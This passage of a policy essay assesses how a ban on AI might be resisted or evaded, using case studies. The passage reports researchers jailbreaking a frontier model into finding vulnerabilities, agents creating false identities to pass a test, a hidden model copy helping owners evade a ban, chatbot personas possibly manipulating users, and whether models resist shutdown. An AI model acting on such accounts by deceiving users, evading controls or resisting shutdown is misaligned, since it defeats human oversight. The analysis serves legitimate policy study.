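Nobody knows how common such people are. Lopez looked through what she calls "hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts", but that figure isn't a count of confirmed cases. She was also searching for the phenomenon, so her sample can't show how rare it is among chatbot users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives a similar account in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent evidence. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, says discussion of the personas has mostly been descriptive and tries to work out what comparing them to parasites would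 predict.

A reader replied to Lopez that these users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in danger. On this view, they are misguided altruists, whatever the persona is doing. The two explanations suggest different government responses. If a persona is manipulating its user, cutting off access should gradually weaken the user's commitment. But someone who sincerely believes a law will kill a friend may become more committed after the shutdown, and more willing to go to prison.

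The table of demands gives a rough upper limit on support for AI rights within #keep4o. About one in eight posts containing a demand raised rights or welfare, but that category includes the rights of users and people in general, so the share calling for AI rights must be smaller. Most of the movement's complaints were about how OpenAI treated its customers.

Current law gives little support for treating an AI system as responsible for its own acts. Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable to escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This rule leaves open whether an AI could ever be a legal person, but it keeps responsibility with people and companies. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would instead let courts fine the AI itself.

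### How many people would lose something

A ban on superintelligence would take nothing from the GPT-4o campaigners, and a ban on frontier development might have helped them. OpenAI removed their model because it had newer ones to offer. If the law had stopped it from training successors, it would have had less reason to retire the old model, though it might still have done so to save money. People attached to a particular AI system fear change, so they could support a freeze on development.

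A ban on running existing models would affect far more people than the retirement of GPT-4o did. Hundreds of millions use general-purpose chatbots every week, and a ban covering all AI would reach nearly everyone else. The share who would resist can't be estimated from the GPT-4o protest. Scaling up the protesters' numbers would exaggerate the likely reaction, because they had refused every newer model on offer and so were unusually attached. But most GPT-4o users accepted a replacement, and a general ban would leave them without one, so the protest could also understate the reaction.

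Pollsters would have to word their questions carefully to separate these groups. Someone can support "a ban on superintelligence" without giving up anything they use, but might answer differently about "a ban on AI such as ChatGPT". A question about "pausing" AI doesn't specify whether existing products would stay online. None of these questions measures resistance, because a person can oppose a law and still obey it. Pollsters would learn more by naming the products and asking whether respondents would give them up, complain or look for an illegal copy, although some would hide an intention to break the law.

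Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. The #keep4o dossier draws on a survey of 645 people about the effects of losing GPT-4o, which the campaign says a researcher prepared for state attorneys general. People who feel badly hurt are the most likely to fill in such a survey. It can document kinds of harm that officials might otherwise miss, such as harm to disabled users, but measuring how common the harm is would require a random sample of ChatGPT users.

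### An AI arguing against its own ban

AI systems could also influence the debate by arguing with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) tested how persuasive they are in four experiments for the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

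| Persuader | Average shift towards the position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No human persuader reliably did better than the AI.

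Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

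In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the original one. AI conversations just before a vote on a ban could therefore matter much more than the same conversations a year earlier. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this.

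The experiments show that an AI can argue well for a position people assign to it, but not that any model would oppose its own prohibition without instructions, or that voters would trust a system with such an obvious interest in the result. The participants were paid to talk for about 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long unpaid. But someone who already talks to an AI companion every evening needs no payment, and may trust it more than any canvasser.

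Companies have a clearer motive to resist a ban than their models do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the firms that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for. A company facing dissolution under the Sanders–Casar bill could instruct its chatbot to criticise the bill, or to refuse to write speeches in favour of it. This would be resistance by the company, with the AI as its tool. Supporters of a ban could also use AI to campaign if they had access to a capable model that its owner had not restricted.

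### Threats from opponents of AI

People also resist when AI is not banned. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their office after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, an activist group. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that an internal message said he had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The allegation concerned one man, so it is weak evidence about the many people who protest against AI peacefully.

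If both sets of reports are accurate, employees of the same company have received threats from people who wanted an AI model kept running and from someone who wanted AI development stopped. A ban might enrage the first kind of opponent and satisfy the second. A government that expected violence from supporters of AI would therefore have to compare it with the violence that might occur without a ban, and the only evidence about either is a few poorly documented threats.

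## Case studies: government restrictions on AI services and computing

Several governments have already cut off an AI service or restricted computing. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the United States forced a frontier model offline in June 2026, China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and the United States has limited exports of AI chips since 2022. These restrictions can serve as rough natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by an outside event with similar people who were not. The Italian case has the best comparison groups of the four.

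### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced on 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT, and the block began the next day. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. Italy was the first Western country to block the chatbot, and it gave OpenAI until the end of April to comply, according to Pollicino and De Gregorio in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*. OpenAI responded to the Garante's concerns, and ChatGPT was available again in Italy by 28 April.

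Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted releases, the finished versions of programs that developers publish for others to install. On a given day, about 2.4 per cent of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. In the first two working days of the block, the share in Italy was 1.2 percentage points lower than the trend in Austria and France implied, a fall of about half. It had recovered by the third day. Releases by developers who listed no organisation did not change, and neither did broader measures of activity.

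Kreitmeir and Raschky later revised their 50 per cent estimate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a much larger sample, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall drop in output. Developers with newer accounts were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced developers did slightly worse at routine jobs such as resolving reported faults. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners lost time to mistakes they couldn't spot.

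Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) thought a window of a few days was too short, so in *Beyond Code* they followed developers for four months and found a loss.

| Study | Developers | Comparison countries | Period during the block | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | First 2 working days | Releases down about 50%, only among developers with an organisation |
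| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First 4 working days | No significant overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Down 6.4% |

The length of the window can't explain the whole disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues also found a drop of 8.7 per cent when they looked only at the first week. They counted how much developers did, while the revised study mainly measured whether a developer did anything at all on a given day. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they switched to counts, so the choice of comparison countries or of activities may matter too. Together, the later studies suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 reduced Italian programmers' output by between zero and several per cent. ChatGPT was only four months old then, and other coding tools stayed available. A ban today would affect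 people who have relied on much better tools for years, so the Italian figure is probably too low to use as a forecast.

Italians began looking for ways around the block immediately. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after it began. On Google's 0-to-100 scale, they were 52 points above the level Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. The effect faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entrances to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Bonabi and colleagues found that VPN searches returned to normal once the block ended. Neither study could count how many people got through to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs on work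 computers, so much of the evasion may have happened at home.

A longer restriction seems to have worked no better. OpenAI offers ChatGPT only in a list of permitted countries, and *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of its use in scientific papers from computing, engineering and biomedicine. Use was generally higher in countries not on the list, and people had begun selling workarounds soon after the launch. The restriction failed to keep determined professionals out, but it didn't necessarily increase use, because scientists in those countries may have needed more help with English.

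In both cases, people got around the rule by connecting to a service that still ran legally in another country. People could evade one country's ban on running existing models the same way, unless the government also blocked foreign services or persuaded their owners to refuse its citizens. A VPN would not help if every provider had shut down.

### The 18 days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside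 or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The letter required a licence for each transfer of the models to a foreigner and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a copy that Bloomberg saw (News Times, 2026). It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

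The administration acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The government says Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company says every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. Anthropic has the most to gain from that claim, but the government could have published its evidence if it disagreed.

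The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. A letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both Mythos and Fable. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes this as the end of "an 18-day standoff". Access to Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

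In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding work. The company also promised officials earlier access to powerful models before release, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. This is a mild form of the commitment problem from the bargaining theory of war, since Anthropic made lasting concessions while the government remained free to impose restrictions again.

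#### Who objected

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order set aside. The developer Willison (2026) wrote "Well this is nuts" in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Axios reported uncertainty among allied countries whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss, but described no retaliation. The reaction was quieter than the campaign for GPT-4o, as one would expect if attachment takes time, because Fable had been on sale for three days. Customers could also go back to the model they had used the week before.

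The strongest objections were legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote use. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule under which briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as receiving the technology in it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global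 (2026).

The case shows fairly clearly that a government can shut down a frontier model. The government sent one letter, without notice and under existing laws, and the company complied that evening while saying publicly that the order was wrong. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which would have made a fight with prosecutors especially unwelcome.

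The case provides much less evidence about a lasting ban. Anthropic could expect to offer its product again, and nobody ordered it to destroy the weights, so it had little reason to hide a copy or move abroad. It also thought the precedent was dangerous, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. If every developer were under a permanent order, they would file far more lawsuits and search much harder for gaps in the law.

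#### Whether the model did anything

Fable's behaviour mattered only because it found the vulnerabilities when people asked, although its safeguards should have blocked those requests. In its two accounts, Anthropic mentions no attempt by the model to avoid the suspension.

That silence is weak evidence about whether Fable would have resisted. Many customers use Anthropic's models as agents, so some agents were probably in the middle of a task when access ended. In laboratory shutdown tests, a model receives an order and can respond to it. But a provider can stop accepting requests without giving the model an order, and an agent whose next request goes unanswered produces no more output.

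### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Of the four cases, China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest to outlawing a use of computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that race to solve a calculation, and the winner of each round receives new coins. In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and in September the central government banned mining nationwide.

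The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates each country's share of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin. It uses the internet addresses of miners in cooperating pools, which are groups of miners who share their winnings.

| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| May 2021, as the crackdown began | 44% |
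| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Bitcoin's total computing power fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, close to China's previous share, so most Chinese miners must have unplugged their machines at first. Many then shipped them abroad. The American share rose from about 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's from about 8 to 18 per cent. Worldwide computing power was back to its old level by the end of the year. This displacement caused trouble for the new hosts. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity and cut power to its miners in January 2022.

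Nobody could have built enough capacity to go from nothing to 22 per cent between August and September, when the government was also tightening the ban. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept going, or soon restarted, behind foreign proxy services that disguised their location, and grew less careful over time. They mention small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid as ways of staying hidden. The zero for July and August was therefore probably false, and a government that relied on it would have concluded too early that the ban had worked. In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining was growing again in China, with an estimated 14 per cent of the world total, although the ban was still in force.

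The ban cut China's share of mining by roughly half within a few months but had not ended mining there after four years. A government worried about electricity or financial speculation might be content with that reduction. The same reduction would be a failure if the ban were meant to prevent something that only one laboratory has to build once.

AI training would be harder to hide than mining in one respect. Mining machines barely need to communicate, so an owner can scatter them among warehouses with ordinary internet connections. Chips that train a large model need much faster connections to each other, which favours big sites. Running a finished model is more like mining, since each copy can work alone. So China's experience with mining is a better guide to a ban on running existing models than to a ban on training new ones.

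Bitcoin mining is easier to police than AI in another respect, because anyone can work out the network's total computing power from its public ledger. That is how researchers knew that the machines had stopped in June and restarted elsewhere. AI has no such ledger, so a forbidden training run on a thousand chips would not show up in any public record.

### Smuggled AI chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Within about a month, Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip whose slower connections kept it just within the limits. Officials took a year to close this loophole. Smuggling grew at the same time, as companies in places such as Malaysia and Singapore bought chips lawfully and sent them on to China.

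Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export controls in spring 2025, or about 16,000 chips at around $60,000 each. Nvidia was selling about $40 billion worth of data center equipment a quarter, so these chips made up roughly 2 or 3 per cent of sales, which an auditor looking only at totals could easily overlook.

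Court cases show how the trade works. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips, some with Nvidia's labels replaced by those of an invented company. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over the diversion of servers to China. They alleged that the group set out dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had gone. A court has yet to decide whether that is true. A national chip register would be open to the same trick, so inspectors would need to test the machines as well as count them.

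Smuggling figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because the policy changed. In January the United States began to consider licences for selling H200 chips to China, where smugglers had been taking them. Some chips that had been contraband could now arrive legally, so a fall in smuggling would not mean that enforcement had improved.

These quantities are large next to what a hidden project would need. The MIRI draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, and 16 H100s would take about two years to perform that many. The same work divides roughly as follows, if the chips ran equally efficiently in larger clusters:

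| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily intelligence agencies could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably able to |

A smuggler who diverted 1,000 chips, under 1 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024, could break that limit in under two weeks. Training a frontier model on the same cluster would take years, because it requires far more computing than the limit allows.

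Smuggled chips in China go to owners whose government has no wish to enforce American law, and who can install them in an ordinary data center with a normal electricity contract. Someone defying a ban at home would have to hide a cluster's building, power supply and staff from the local police, as well as the chip purchases. The smuggling figures therefore show that export controls let many chips through when the destination country doesn't help enforce them, but they are much weaker evidence that a cluster could survive in a country whose government is determined to find it.

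### People did all the evading

In each of these cases, the biggest and most visible companies obeyed at once or found a legal way around the restriction, and most of the evasion came later or from smaller players. Nearly all of the evasion depended on another country to host a server, house mining machines or serve as a transit point for chips. Governments eased three of the four restrictions. Italy let ChatGPT return after OpenAI made changes, and the United States did the same for Anthropic's models and later loosened its limits on chip sales. China kept its ban on mining but tolerated, or failed to find, a good deal of it.

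In none of the four cases could the banned system act for itself. The ChatGPT of early 2023 mostly answered questions, and mining machines and chips do nothing to escape a raid. Fable 5 could carry out long tasks with tools, but Anthropic controlled the servers and could cut it off. If an owner wanted to keep a hidden copy of such a model running, the copy could act as an agent and help with what people did in these cases, such as renting foreign servers, inventing front companies and disguising locations. The agents in the July incidents did some similar things to pass a test, including creating false identities. They might do the same if an owner asked, even if they did not care about their own survival.

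## Case studies: bans on alcohol, biological weapons and human cloning

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is only five years old. Older prohibitions better show what happens over decades, and three of them turned out very differently. Millions of Americans still wanted to drink after the United States outlawed the alcohol trade in 1920. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but secretly built the world's largest programme. Hardly anybody has tried to clone a person or alter a baby's genes, partly because most scientists opposed doing so.

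### Alcohol: what Prohibition did to drinking

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect on 17 January 1920, a year after enough states had ratified it. It outlawed making, selling and transporting alcohol, with exceptions for medicine, religion and some home production. It did not outlaw drinking, though some states and cities had stricter laws. The ban closed the brewing industry, which had been the country's fifth-largest manufacturing industry, according to *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020).

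There are no sales figures for illegal alcohol, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred consumption from death rates, mental health records and crime statistics. Researchers can measure how cirrhosis deaths or drunkenness arrests vary with alcohol sales in years when sales were legal, then use that relationship to estimate drinking in the years without sales figures. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose over the next several years to between 60 and 70 per cent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

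These stand-ins for sales have weaknesses. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but new cases take years or decades to develop. If drinking rose again during the 1920s, the death rate might not show it until much later. Arrests also depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. And the decline in cirrhosis started before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had little effect on cirrhosis, while earlier federal measures against alcohol may have contributed to its decline.

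Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests that illegal sellers saved so much by avoiding taxes and regulations that prices may not have risen much. Jacks and colleagues disagree. They cite an estimate that prices were at least five times higher, and report that consumption in 1934, the first year after repeal, was only 37 per cent of its 1910 peak. That figure probably leaves out alcohol still bought from bootleggers, but it would be surprisingly low if the ban had had no effect.

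"Prohibition failed" can mean that it did not end drinking or that it did not reduce it. The first is undisputed. The second is much less clear, and the evidence on balance suggests that Prohibition reduced drinking by a lot at first and by less later. A person can accept that and still think the reduction did not justify the ban.

Prohibition did harm partly by changing what people drank. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that regards Prohibition as a failure, points out that a smuggler's biggest expense is avoiding detection, which favours strong drinks in small bottles. Beer prices rose by more than 700 per cent and spirit prices by only 270 per cent, and Cato says Americans drank more spirits than before. A ban on running AI models could similarly push people who meant to break it towards small models that fit on an ordinary computer, and give them a reason to make those models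 more capable.

### Gangsters, drunks and infants

Illegal alcohol sellers can't take a rival to court, so some settle disputes by force. But fewer people drinking should mean fewer drunken fights. Which effect was larger seems to depend on the time and place.

Violence rose in some places that strictly enforced bans on alcohol. *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999) found that homicide rates in the United States rose when enforcement of alcohol and drug laws increased. After South Carolina banned private liquor sales in 1893, homicide rose by 30 to 60 per cent in the counties that enforced the ban more strictly, according to *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*. Research by Emily Owens, summarised on the LSE USAPP blog (2014), found instead that black-market killings in the early twentieth century roughly offset the fall in drunken killings, and that the growth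 of cities had more to do with the overall homicide rate.

Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, may help reconcile some of these results. Using city data from 1911 to 1929, he found that state bans reduced homicides as soon as enforcement began, but had no measurable effect after three years. Perhaps drunken violence fell at once while criminals needed time to organise. If so, a government that judged a ban by its first year would overestimate its lasting benefit.

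Repeal provides another test because American cities legalised alcohol at different times. Jacks and colleagues compared 963 cities between 1933 and 1936. Where sales became legal, homicides fell by 14.7 per cent and deaths from miscellaneous accidents, which included poisoning by bad liquor, fell by 10.1 per cent, or about 3,400 fewer urban deaths a year in total. But in earlier work the same researchers had attributed about 4,500 additional infant deaths a year to repeal. On these figures, repeal caused more deaths than it prevented.

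Infant mortality also rose in counties that stayed dry but bordered wet ones. The increase was 2.8 deaths per 1,000 births, slightly more than in the wet counties themselves. A local ban evidently gave limited protection when people could buy alcohol a short drive away.

Prohibition ended through lawful politics. Support weakened through the 1920s as people worried about crime and federal power, and then the Depression cut federal revenue. Before the First World War, about 35 per cent of that revenue had come from brewing and distilling. Some very wealthy people funded the repeal campaign because they hoped alcohol taxes would spare them higher income and inheritance taxes. Congress and President Roosevelt allowed weak beer and wine in March 1933, and by 5 December the states had ratified the repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment. An AI ban written into ordinary law would be easier to undo,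 and a recession might bring together the same alliance of disappointed users, investors and finance ministers.

### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. When American and Soviet negotiators settled the text, they removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

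The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 Biopreparat sites and estimates that they employed at least 50,000 people at their height, with another 15,000 in the defence ministry's laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. At least seven factories were ready to start producing germs in thousand-ton quantities within a year of an order to prepare for war.

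Western governments missed nearly all of this for 17 years. They had closed intelligence desks and let their experts retire, and Davis thinks they were so preoccupied with nuclear weapons that they stopped taking biological ones seriously. They also had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, refused to let independent scientists investigate, and took 13 years to admit the accident.

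People who left the Soviet programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The programme continued even after that. Western leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, kept denying that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Talks on visits to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

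#### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the program to one ambitious biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov. He wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science lagged badly, and realized he could get it through the army. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The story may not be true, but the same temptation would exist under an AI ban, since laboratories that could no longer sell products might offer their services to the military.

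Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that the United States had really ended its biological weapons programme. The secret police told scientists in the Soviet programme that American work was continuing, and a Soviet delegation that toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. Until mid-1971, American agencies had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this deception did not change the Soviet decision. According to a Federation of American Scientists review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it may have strengthened an existing suspicion.

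Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat with little fear of discovery, and the United States had no accepted way to prove that it wasn't cheating. The treaty also made the Soviet programme harder to find, because once the programme was illegal, officials gave it a higher level of secrecy than nuclear weapons.

Inspections would not necessarily have solved the problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went into Iraq, which had taken some of the equipment for an anthrax and botulinum factory from civilian plants of the kind that make vaccines. Davis wrote that eight years later the full extent of the Iraqi programme was still unknown. Soviet planners had expected more intrusive arms control and were trying to develop small, mobile production units that inspectors would not find. Still, regular visits would have made it much harder to pass off tens of thousands of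 weapons workers as a drug industry. An AI project could use a similar disguise, because a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

More than half a century after the treaty was signed, its members are still arguing about verification. A working group they set up in 2022 has the issue on its agenda and will hold its tenth session in December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Yet biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Some of that is surely because the weapons are awkward to use and can infect the side that releases them. A weak treaty may be enough if the aim is to keep most countries from acquiring a weapon, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that even one violation would be disastrous.

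### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish researchers cloned a sheep named Dolly from an adult cell in 1996, and people immediately began to worry about human clones. Thirty years later, there is still no confirmed human clone. One scientist is known to have made babies using a related technique, heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child could pass the change on.

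The laws against these practices are a patchwork. In a survey of 106 countries, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found 96 with relevant policy documents. Of the 106, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none clearly permitted it. Rules for laboratory work on embryos that will never become babies were much looser:

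| Policy on editing embryos for research only | Countries |
|---|---|
| No policy either way | 56 |
| Prohibited, in four cases with exceptions | 23 |
| Permitted | 11 |
| Unclear | 6 |

The survey sorted countries by the text of their policy documents, which range from criminal statutes to guidelines. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) acknowledged in a reply to a critic that they did not examine each policy in its national context. The count therefore can't show how many of the 75 countries would prosecute anyone.

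Legal wording also caused trouble for Britain's controls on human cloning. In 2001 an English court ruled that a cloned embryo fell outside the country's embryo law, which defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and Parliament had to pass a new act within weeks. The United States has never passed a federal law against reproductive cloning. Since 2015, Congress has blocked gene-edited babies through a clause in its annual spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering applications to create them.

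#### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the girls ran the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

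When He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos, China had guidelines against it but no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It found that he had forged ethics documents. A third edited child had been born by then. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

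A journalist, rather than an inspector, exposed He Jiankui's experiment after finding his entry in a register of clinical trials, just before he announced it himself. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none had raised the alarm in public. If he had wanted only healthy children and not fame, the experiment might still be secret. He Jiankui is the only person known to have broken this ban, but others may have done so without publicizing it.

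The reaction of He Jiankui's colleagues probably did more to deter others than his prison sentence. Scientists had been calling for a voluntary moratorium since 2015, when a Chinese team edited nonviable human embryos for the first time (Bio-IT World, *How the World's Governments Have Regulated Human Genome Editing*, 2016). After He's announcement, researchers around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and some of the pioneers of gene editing called for a formal moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Biologists depend on grants, journals, hospitals and their reputations, and He lost nearly all of these.

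#### Why so few people wanted it

The ban on human cloning was also easier to maintain because nobody was giving up very much. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening embryos or using donated eggs or sperm. As a fertility treatment, cloning would have done more harm than good. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a clinic with that record in women would have faced legal action and gone out of business. Armies did not want clones either, because they would take 18 years to grow up.

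It is hard to say how much the laws achieved, because they may have stopped something that would hardly have happened anyway. The next few years should be a better test, because investors have become interested. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Gary Marchant, a law professor whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024), warns that differences between national rules could cause substantial problems. One such problem would be a clinic looking for a permissive country.

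### The technologies nobody remembers

Three cases can't show how often bans work, especially when two of them are famous for going wrong. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected a longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and have given up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The English sawmill is a good example for sceptics of enforcement, because investors avoided mechanical saws for centuries in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

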